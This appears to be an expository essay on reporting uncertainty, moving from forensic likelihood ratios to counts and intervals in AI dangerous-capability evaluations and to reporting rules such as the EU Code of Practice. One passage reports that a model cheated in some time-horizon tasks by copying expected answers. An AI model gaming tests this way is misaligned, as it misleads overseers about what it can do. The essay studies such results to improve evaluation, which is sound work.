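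The researchers' lattice starts with the assumption that measurements of fragments from one window follow a bell curve, as earlier textbook analyses assumed. The next levels allow heavier tails, then any symmetric distribution with one peak, then any distribution that is either symmetric or single-peaked, and finally any continuous distribution. For each shape, the researchers tried 15 widths, and they combined every choice with several models of how windows differ.

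One of these models, called Jump, is deliberately extreme. It stays inside the band but puts as many windows as possible at exactly the average index of the fragments in this case.

They conclude that the choice of distribution can substantially change the reported ratio. In a rough calculation from their data, the likelihood ratio is about 200 if fragments of a window follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that a standard textbook uses. Smoothing the data on windows as much as the band allows lowers it to about 135. The Jump model lowers it to about 16, because under that model about one window in 18 has exactly the index in question.

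Lund and Iyer admit that an analyst might find the Jump model unrealistic. They include it because an analyst who sets a test for plausibility should consider every model that passes. But no glassmaker would produce so many windows with one exact index, and the model puts that index wherever the fragments in the case happen to be. That such a model passes shows that the test is too loose, not that the evidence is weak. The drop from 200 to 135 seems a fairer measure of the uncertainty about how windows differ, though it leaves out the other assumptions. Lund and Iyer say that their ranges are too narrow in one respect, because they assume that fragments vary in the same way in every window.

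The plausibility test is also a choice, and a stricter test would give a narrower range, so Taroni and colleagues' complaint about lower bounds applies here as well. The pyramid at least shows several ranges, each with its assumptions, so a reader can see which assumption most affects the range.

A second example uses simulated fingerprints and much more data. A computer program scored the similarity of 10,000 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. The highest score for different fingers was 36, so the range of plausible likelihood ratios for a score of 37 had a lower limit but no upper limit. A common smoothing method, applied to the raw scores with its default settings, produced a model that failed the plausibility test. If an analyst had reported a single likelihood ratio from that model, readers could not have told from the number that the model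 had failed.

### Replies to Lund and Iyer

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the argument a straw man because, they say, nobody recommends that jurors replace their own ratio with the expert's. In court, the expert explains how she reached her ratio, lawyers cross-examine her, other experts may disagree, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies her opinion. Jurors are also unlikely to think in terms of odds.

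It is partly fair to say that nobody tells jurors to replace their own likelihood ratio with the expert's. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, concede that they know of nobody who explicitly says jurors shouldn't use their own ratios. But they collect passages from the forensic literature that, in their reading, endorse the replacement or seem to support it indirectly. If jurors don't multiply their odds by the expert's number, it also matters much less that they can't multiply them by an interval, so defenders of a single value can't easily raise that objection while saying that nobody expects the multiplication.

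Gittelson and colleagues also reject the idea that the expert's ratio might differ from a true one. In their view, a likelihood ratio describes what someone knows, so the expert and the juror each have their own. This is consistent, but a juror who is thinking of adopting the expert's ratio still needs to know whether another competent expert would have reported 200 or 16.

They are close to Lund and Iyer on sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating a result under different assumptions. They call it good practice and say courts already explore an expert's assumptions, sometimes in depth. They add that the choice of statistical model often accounts for only a small part of the possible variation in the ratio. This seems to be a reason for a broader analysis than Lund and Iyer's, since it implies that the glass ranges leave out most of the uncertainty.

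Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary on *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, defend the likelihood ratio with a mathematical argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1989. They assume that the value of evidence depends only on its probability under each of the two hypotheses, and that adding an irrelevant fact can't change that value. Suppose some evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the suspect is the source and 0.2 if he isn't. If an unrelated fair coin also lands heads, the combined probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The difference between them has halved, but the ratio is still 4. Only the ratio, or something calculated from it, always stays the same when an irrelevant fact is added.

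This is a good argument against, for example, measuring evidence by a difference in probabilities. But it takes the two probabilities as given, so it doesn't establish whose they should be or what to do when several models produce different ones. Lund and Iyer's objection is about those questions.

### What would help a court

Martire and colleagues, who include psychologists and a legal scholar, consider the question in terms of what a court needs. They partly agree that a personal probability doesn't need its own measure of uncertainty. But they argue that even if an opinion can't be right or wrong, it can mislead, and courts need to know how often such opinions mislead.

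They doubt that a ratio based on an examiner's experience can contain all the relevant uncertainty. People remember striking cases more easily than ordinary ones, and the first and last cases in a series better than those in the middle. People often don't notice that the cases they remember are unrepresentative. Experience improves judgement only if the work is fairly predictable and people find out when they are wrong. In casework, an examiner may never learn who left the trace.

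Martire and colleagues therefore want courts to know how much qualified examiners differ when they assess the same evidence. This variation resembles the between-trial variation in the example of the three teams, and an individual examiner can't include it in her own ratio. Examiners who agree closely may still share the same mistake, so researchers also need to test them on cases with known answers.

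In their 2024 paper, Lund and Iyer give a central role to tests in which experts compare samples whose sources are known. A juror who follows Bayes's rule should treat the expert's statement as one more piece of evidence and ask how probable it is under each hypothesis. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of about 200, and in past tests experts made similar statements in 40% of comparisons where the two samples had the same source and in 1% of those where they didn't. For a juror who relies on these tests, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 40. If the expert reports a range of ratios instead, the juror doesn't have to multiply odds by the range and needs to know only how often experts give such a range in each kind of case.

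This answers Taroni and colleagues' practical objection, but it is demanding for a juror and requires many tests that resemble the case. If only 20 comparisons of samples from different sources were available and none produced such a statement, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and the ratio as low as 3.

Defenders of the single value don't fully agree about testing. Biedermann and colleagues write that nobody can validate an expert's single probability assessment beyond checking that it obeys the rules of probability. Gittelson and colleagues say that calibration and validation studies show that reported ratios are appropriate. Both can be true, because a forecaster's 70% chance of rain can be checked only over many such forecasts. A method for calculating likelihood ratios can likewise be tested over many comparisons. If its ratios are well calibrated, a ratio of 100 should occur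 100 times as often when the samples have the same source as when they don't.

In *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, Taylor and Balding (2020) oppose giving a court both a likelihood ratio and a numerical measure of its uncertainty. They accept that error rates and confidence intervals can be useful in fields where examiners claim to identify a source, as fingerprint examiners do. For likelihood ratios, they would use sensitivity analysis to help choose a value that is informative and not unfair to the defendant. In the glass example, a scientist who found that reasonable models gave ratios between 135 and 200 might report 135.

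This would be simple for a jury, and it avoids the false precision of an interval based on sampling error alone. But the court has to depend on the scientist's judgement about which alternatives are reasonable. If the defence receives the full analysis, its own expert can challenge that judgement.

### What divides the two sides

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that likelihood ratios can be useful, that jurors may reject an expert's ratio, and that a court should hear what data and methods produced it. No one who argues for reporting uncertainty relies on averaging ratios to get 5,050. The two sides still disagree about whether the court should see a range and what the range would describe.

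Taroni and colleagues have the better argument when the uncertainty is about a rate within an agreed model. The scientist should average over the rate and report the result with the counts. An interval for 1/p is optional, and is mainly useful to someone who might collect more data or combine several matches.

Uncertainty about the model is harder to remove by averaging. An analyst can give each model a probability and average over them too, but Lund and Iyer point out that other people would choose different weights. If two models give ratios of 200 and 16, the method that produced 198 gives an average of about 30 with equal weights, and about 180 with a weight of 1% on the model with the lower ratio. A juror who hears only "30" or "180" doesn't learn how much the figure depends on the weights. Here it seems right to report the results of the main alternatives separately and to state plainly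 the assumption behind each.

Critics of ranges fear that juries won't know what to do with several numbers, and that lawyers will use any range to dismiss good evidence. The second fear had some basis, since Gittelson and colleagues report that someone raised Lund and Iyer's argument in an Australian case 11 days after they published it. But Lund and Iyer didn't claim that all likelihood ratios are unreliable, and they expected the least uncertainty for DNA samples with plenty of material from few people. They thought a thorough analysis would probably lead most people to accept the ratio in those cases.

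### Standards and practice

Guidance for forensic scientists mostly favors reporting a single value. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published a guideline on how examiners should use their own probabilities to assign a likelihood ratio. The guideline also allows them to convert the number to a verbal scale. Lund and Iyer note that nobody can multiply odds by a phrase. A verbal report therefore gives up the main practical advantage that defenders claim for a single number.

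*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, guidance published in 2022, states that probabilities are personal and that an uncertain event has no correct probability. It therefore says scientists "assign" a likelihood ratio rather than "estimate" it. This wording follows from Taroni and colleagues' position, since an estimate normally comes with an interval.

In the United States, experts have presented likelihood ratios in court for more than 20 years. By 2018, according to Gittelson and colleagues, they were becoming the most common way to present DNA evidence there, largely because of *probabilistic genotyping*. This software, which was still controversial in criminal trials in 2025, calculates ratios for samples with DNA from several people. It averages over some unknowns, such as random variation in the strength of the DNA signal, but the analyst normally enters the number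 of contributors. Rerunning it with a different number is an obvious sensitivity analysis, and an interval for the allele frequencies would not show the effect of that change.

The more recent debate concerns validation data as much as intervals. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, a 2024 paper on the use of such data, points out that a verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, which is a different question from whether he left the trace. He may have left it innocently, or it may be unrelated to the crime. With shoe prints and tool marks, someone else may have used his shoe or tool. Each possibility changes the likelihood ratio that matters for the verdict, but an interval around the match probability doesn't account for any of them.

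## What published dangerous-capability evaluations report

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. Readers usually have only the published report, whereas lawyers in court can question a forensic expert about the data behind a number. Some reports give the counts and conditions needed to interpret a success rate, while others give a percentage or a verdict without any counts.

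### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. No earlier model had completed the attack.

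The post gives no interval for this rate, but the 95% Wilson interval calculated from the count is 11% to 60%. This uncertainty hardly matters for whether the model can carry out the attack at all, since one success shows that it can. It matters more for how often the attack would work. If the rate is 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. That chance is 44% if the rate is 11% and 99% if it is 60%.

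A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the result as 6 successes in 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%. The observed rate doubled, but if both versions had the same true rate, an increase at least this large would occur 18% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −12 to +60 percentage points.

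Pooling the trials would give 9 successes in 20 attempts, with an interval of 26% to 66%. That narrower interval describes a mixture of two versions, and neither version necessarily has the pooled rate of 45%. The same institute also ran both trials on the same range, so they can't show how another team's results would differ.

Some other evidence suggests that the newer version is better. It completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the April version never completed it. The April post does not give the number of attempts. If it was also ten, and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would go to the newer version about 11% of the time.

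OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview had the same count in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions skeptics who argue that the two models are about equally good on a range of cyber benchmarks. The equal counts add little support to that argument because, with only ten attempts per model, the true rates could still differ by up to 36 percentage points in either direction.

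AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and expects that a higher limit would improve the results. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The rate against a well-defended company could be far lower, but the ten attempts don't measure how much lower.

The same post reports that Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time. Each model had five runs, but the post doesn't give the number of puzzles, which is at least as important. If the model always solved some puzzles and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points with ten puzzles and 4 with a hundred, however many runs it had.

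### Steps completed

Few attempts succeed completely, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older model's average.

The post's graph shows a band from the worst run to the best, not a confidence interval for the average. If n runs are independent and under the same conditions, the next run has a chance of at least (n − 1)/(n + 1) of falling within the band, which is 82% for ten runs and 67% for five. Three of the models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so their bands could narrow there simply because there were fewer runs. A dashed line marks this drop.

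Counting steps can also make a small trial look larger than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from five independent runs of The Last Ones and groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. That produces 45 results, but a run that fails early misses all the later milestones. An estimate of how often the model finishes is still based on only five independent attempts.

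### Estimating very low rates from milestones

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used milestones to try to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failed attempts, which is impractical if each one lasts for hours. The team therefore divided tasks into stages and tested each separately, starting the model with the earlier stages already complete. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

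Suppose a task has two stages, each with a success rate of 10%, so the whole task has a success rate of 1%. Testers who attempt the whole task 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and the standard error of their estimated rate is 1 percentage point. If they instead attempt each stage 100 times, they can expect about ten successes per stage, and the standard error of the product of the two estimated rates is about 0.4 points. The two approaches take about the same time if each stage takes half as long as the whole task.

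When the model never passed a stage, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert help choose its actions. At each step, the model proposed several actions, and the expert went down the model's ranking until one looked useful. Choosing the first action multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/2, choosing the second by 1/6 and choosing the third by 1/12. If that also failed, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a solution written by a person. That figure can be far too low, because it covers only one of many possible solutions.

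The expert method is flawed because it halves the estimate at each step, even when the model's first choice is always right. It would give a task with ten trivial steps an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, even if the model never failed the task.

The milestone method works only if the model must pass through every stage in order. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed by the expected route and another 4% succeed by skipping the first stage. The method would estimate 1% when the true rate is 5%, and more testing would narrow the interval around 1% without correcting the error.

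Other researchers later tested the method on ten tasks they built for the test, with 100 runs for each whole task and each stage. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten 97.5% intervals contained the success rate measured from whole runs. When only the final answer mattered, three of the ten did. The estimates were usually too low, because the models often reached the answer in ways the milestones did not allow for.

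The estimate also depends on the starting point used for a later stage. In one of the ten tasks, the model passed the first stage in only seven of 100 runs, and the solutions from those seven were poor. Starting the second stage from them made the estimate for the whole task much too low, while starting from a good human-written solution gave an estimate of 4.3%, when the true rate was about 1%. The method is most useful for tasks with only one practical route, such as downloading wallet software, creating a wallet and generating an address. Its tendency to underestimate is a serious fault for safety decisions.

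### Counts behind claims of low capability

Developers also publish results in system cards and model cards, the documents that describe a new model. Singh (2026) audited eight developers in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looking for a claim from each that a model had shown little or no harmful capability or behavior. Singh preferred the earliest document from January 2025 onwards that gave a count, and all the selected documents date from 2025.

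Three of the claims had counts. The upper bounds below come from the formula for trials with no successes.

| Developer and model | Result | 95% upper bound | Quantity it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task | 26% | Success rate per attempt at that task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each | 53% | Share of similar tasks solved within 30 attempts |
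| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% | Share of similar challenges solved within the attempts allowed |

The last two bounds also assume that the tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, which is unlikely if the developer chose them deliberately.

Singh found no suitable document from Mistral among 50 news posts, and the claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not state the number of tests. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm failures for Phi-4-Mini. Zero failures in 20 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and zero in 2,000 with a rate of up to 0.15%. As Singh points out, the 0% may also be rounded, in which case the model might have failed some tests.

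One claim per developer is too few to establish how common the practice is. A developer may give denominators elsewhere in the same document, and the search favored early documents, so its results are weak evidence about current system cards. Even the reported counts can't be pooled, because some count attempts and others count tasks.

### Why "solved within 30 attempts" is one result

Developers often count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. With 30 attempts, this measure is called pass@30. If the attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the task has a 79% chance of counting as solved. A task that the model solved once in 30 attempts counts the same as one it solved all 30 times, so a reader can't recover the success rate from the result.

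The loss is just as large with several tasks. Suppose a model solves half of a large set of tasks within 30 attempts. Every task might have a success rate of about 2.3% per attempt, or half the tasks might have a rate of 100% and the rest zero, for an average of 50%.

A zero preserves more information, because it means that every attempt at every task failed. If Anthropic's testers used all 30 attempts on each of the four tasks, the model failed 120 times. It would be a mistake to treat these as 120 independent attempts at one rate and report an upper bound of 2.5%. Each task had only 30 failures, so its rate could be as high as 9.5%. The bound in the table is 53% because there were only four results from which to estimate the rate for tasks in general.

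The number of attempts allowed should also be the same for every task, so that the results are comparable. In the Gemini tests it ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the complexity of the challenge. A challenge that the model solves on 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of counting as solved with five attempts and a 79% chance with 30.

Pass@30 is still a sensible measure for some risks, because an attacker who can easily retry and recognise a success needs only one of 30 attempts to succeed. If a report gives the number of successes for each task, readers can work out both pass@30 and the success rate per attempt.

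### Cheating and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It said "at least" because longer horizons are hard to measure with its existing tasks. The statistical lower limit is 8.5 hours, not 16.

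The upper end of that interval is about 6.5 times its lower end. The choice of scoring rule made an even larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in some attempts, and METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. The highest estimate is at least about 24 times the lowest. An interval around any one of these estimates would not reflect the difference between scoring rules, and more attempts under the same rule would not reduce that difference.

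The same problem can arise in a trial of ten attempts. Suppose Team C learned that the model had found the answer file in two of its five successful attempts. Counting those two as successes gives an observed rate of 50%, counting them as failures gives 30%, and dropping them gives 3 in 8, or 37.5%.

The three rules measure different things. For someone who needs the work done, an attempt in which the model copied the expected answer is a failure because it produces nothing useful. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate a dangerous capability. Dropping the attempt assumes that the model would have done as well on it as on the others, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Reporting all three estimates, as METR did, is better than choosing one and adding an interval.

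Forecasts based on such measurements are also uncertain because the estimated trend can change within months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first trend multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a new one.

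### A randomized trial with 153 novices

Tests of a model working alone don't show how much it would help a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such help with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

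Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%, Wilson interval 2.0% to 12.6%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%, Wilson interval 2.8% to 14.5%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

Each participant counts as one attempt here, although participants could retry each task as often as they liked. The 5.2% is therefore the share of people who succeeded within eight weeks, a measure similar to the share of tasks solved within 30 attempts.

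The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples and missing control groups, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth planning for. This trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase, from 6.6% to 33%, but it was not large enough to detect a twofold one.

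The same paper suggests treating an infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability, since it means people can do something with AI that they could not do without it. In a small study, an infinite ratio could easily occur by chance. If 6.6% of people would succeed without AI, a control group of ten would have no successes about half the time, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

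### How the estimate moved from 0.8 to 1.4

Only nine people completed the main sequence, so Hong and colleagues also looked at the results for individual tasks. People with AI did better on four of the five.

| Task | Success rate with AI divided by rate without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
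| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

After the trial, they combined these results using a hierarchical model of each participant's success or failure on each task. The chance of success depends on the task's difficulty, the effect of AI on that task and the participant's skill. The effects of AI on the tasks come from a common distribution, so the model partially pools them, with tasks in place of teams. The skill term reflects that someone who does well on one task will probably do well on others. The researchers then used the fitted model to simulate participants' results with and without AI, and calculated the ratio.

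For the main sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio is below 1, but the estimate is above 1 because the individual tasks provide more evidence than the nine completions. If one more person with AI and one fewer without it had finished, the observed ratio would have been 1.23. For new participants and a new task of the same general kind, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

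The researchers compared this model with three others by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Adding participants' skill improved the score by more than 50 points. Partial pooling across tasks improved it by only about 2, from −310.8 to −309.0, which is little evidence for or against the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks. This is unsurprising with only five tasks, and it means the prior on how much the effects vary could matter. The alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but the researchers varied the model's structure in this comparison, not its priors.

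The tasks were also not independent trials. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, and they chose how to divide their time between tasks. A larger problem is that the ratio of success rates depends on how hard the task is, even when help improves the odds equally. About 78% of the people without AI passed the liquid-measuring task, so help could have raised that rate by a factor of at most 1.3. Tripling the odds of success would multiply a 55% success rate by 1.4 but a 6.6% rate by 2.6. The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task is therefore a weak guide to how much AI helps on the hardest tasks, where help might matter most.

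Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. These results are not independent, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A model that used each person's furthest step in each task gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped, which is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results in the same direction would provide.

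These results come from one laboratory, one group of mostly undergraduate novices and the models of mid-2025. Participants who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. More skilled users, newer models or better tools could give a different rate, and the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 does not account for this.

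## Whether such reporting should be required

Current rules on advanced AI mostly let developers decide how to report the uncertainty in a success rate. There is a strong case for requiring them to publish the counts and conditions of every trial, which would take almost no effort. The case for requiring an interval is weaker, and the case for requiring a full hierarchical analysis is weaker still when there are only a few trials.

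### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as voluntary and confirms that it is adequate for this purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

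That chapter comes from *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to evaluate their models with high scientific rigour, which includes *internal validity*, meaning that the results are accurate for the setting of the test. According to the glossary, internal validity "may be shown by, e.g." large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size). These are only examples, since the list doesn't use the word "including", which the glossary reserves for lists that set a minimum. A developer could therefore try to show internal validity in other ways, such as by inspecting transcripts closely.

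Appendix 3.2 covers *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve. This duty is firmer than anything on sampling error in the chapter.

Before releasing a model, signatories send a report on it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these companies. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and to describe how the developer ran and scored the tests. It doesn't mention intervals or the number of attempts, although a description of how a test was run would be incomplete without that number. Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can't replace the number of attempts and successes, because if a model succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts,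 five randomly chosen transcripts would include no success 58% of the time.

The public may learn less than the AI Office does. Signatories need only publish a summary of the report, with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Measure 4.1 deals with uncertainty more directly. Developers must decide whether a risk is acceptable with a *safety margin* that allows for the limits of their assessments, such as weak elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments. This is sensible, but a margin applied to the observed success rate has no effect when every attempt fails. Suppose a developer lowers its limit from 10% to 5%. A model with a true rate of 10% still has a 35% chance of no successes in ten attempts, and 0% is below any limit the developer might choose. The margin has to apply to an upper bound on the true rate,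 or to another figure that depends on the number of attempts.

The same problem affects an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If the true rates are 20% for the old model and 40% for the new one, the new model will score no higher than the old one 22% of the time with ten attempts each, but only about 0.1% of the time with a hundred. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to allow for measurement error with a wide enough safety margin, but don't say how to calculate the margin.

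### STREAM, government guidance and state laws

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a more specific standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. For each item, a report can meet a minimum or earn full credit. The minimum for uncertainty is a measure such as a confidence interval or standard error, and full credit also requires the number of evaluation runs. Other items cover the number of questions, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

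For tests with few attempts, it would be better to reverse the first two requirements. Readers can calculate any interval they like from the count, but a standard error reported without it can be badly misleading. For example, a report on Team A could give "0%, standard error 0" and still technically meet the minimum.

McCaslin and colleagues also expect most reports to give a model's average and maximum scores. The maximum is reasonable for a risk assessment, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, but it depends heavily on the number of runs, so a developer that wants a low maximum can run the test fewer times. In their invented example, ten runs have an average score of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 60% and the best of a hundred about 68%.

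Their example gives a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% for the average. This interval seems to describe how much the average would vary if the developer repeated the same benchmark, not how much it would change with new questions. A rule that requires "a confidence interval" needs to specify which kind of variation the interval should cover.

Governments have mostly issued advice. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, still referred to the draft in its July paper, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That paper recommends reporting results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and using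 worst-case statistics to assess risk. It excludes tests of AI agents, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results, so its advice doesn't directly cover many of the evaluations where counts are smallest.

The network also suggests reserving 20–30% of a benchmark's questions for the final test, so that developers don't tune a model's instructions to the questions that will decide its score. This can make the estimated success rate less precise. A benchmark of 100 questions might leave 25 for the final test. If the model solved none of them, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 11.3%, compared with 3.0% if it solved none of the full 100. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. But a reader who sees only "0%" can't tell whether the developer used 25 questions or 100.

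State laws in the US are less detailed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require them to report sample sizes or intervals. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. Such records would normally include the number of attempts, but the bill didn't require developers to state the uncertainty in their results. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

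### What readers lose without the counts

The main reason to require researchers to report uncertainty is that "0%" could mean 0 successes in 10 attempts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 26%, or 0 in 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%.

A limit on the observed success rate also rewards developers for testing less. Suppose a model passes if it succeeds in at most 10% of attempts, and its true rate is 15%. It passes 85% of the time if the developer makes one attempt, 54% of the time with ten and 10% of the time with a hundred. A developer that tests more is therefore more likely to find the same model over the limit than one that tests less. If neither has to publish the number of attempts, the developer that tests more will also look worse.

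Requiring an upper bound below 10% reverses this incentive, because the developer of a safe model then gains by testing more. No model can pass with fewer than 29 attempts. A model with a true rate of 1% passes 75% of the time if the developer plans 29 attempts, and 98% of the time if the developer plans 61 and allows up to two successes.

McCaslin and colleagues also argue from history, citing Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. Both companies deceived people deliberately, and a rule about intervals would not have prevented that. The cases still support the more general point that outsiders need enough detail to check a company's safety claims.

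### Errors that an interval leaves out

Critics of a requirement to report uncertainty can reply that sampling error is often the smallest problem. If a model succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the Wilson interval of 3.8% to 6.5% looks precise, even if better tools would raise the rate to 30%. The METR results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the scoring rule can also matter more than sampling error.

Evaluators have good reason to state which sources of variation an interval covers, because an analysis may miss some of them. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes a warning in NIST's draft that an analysis may not account for factors such as the format of the instructions or the conditions of the task. The researchers want evaluators to measure this variation by rewording instructions, changing data formats and simulating technical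 faults. In their own protocol they run each task five times, and they argue that a single run can't establish that a model is reliable.

The criticism is much weaker for small trials, because ten attempts leave a wide range of plausible rates even if the elicitation is perfect. Elicitation research also needs statistics. If successes rise from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 under new instructions, the rise could be due to chance. Even if the instructions made no difference, at least three of the four successes would fall in the second ten attempts 29% of the time. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether a developer improved its elicitation or was lucky.

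### Cost and secrecy

Reporting a count takes no extra work, and a Wilson interval takes a few seconds to calculate, but running more attempts can be expensive. At $300 each, ten attempts cost $3,000, the 29 needed to rule out a rate of 10% cost $8,700, and the 299 needed to rule out 1% cost almost $90,000. A small testing company might reasonably fear that if it has to report wide intervals, it will eventually have to run enough attempts to narrow them.

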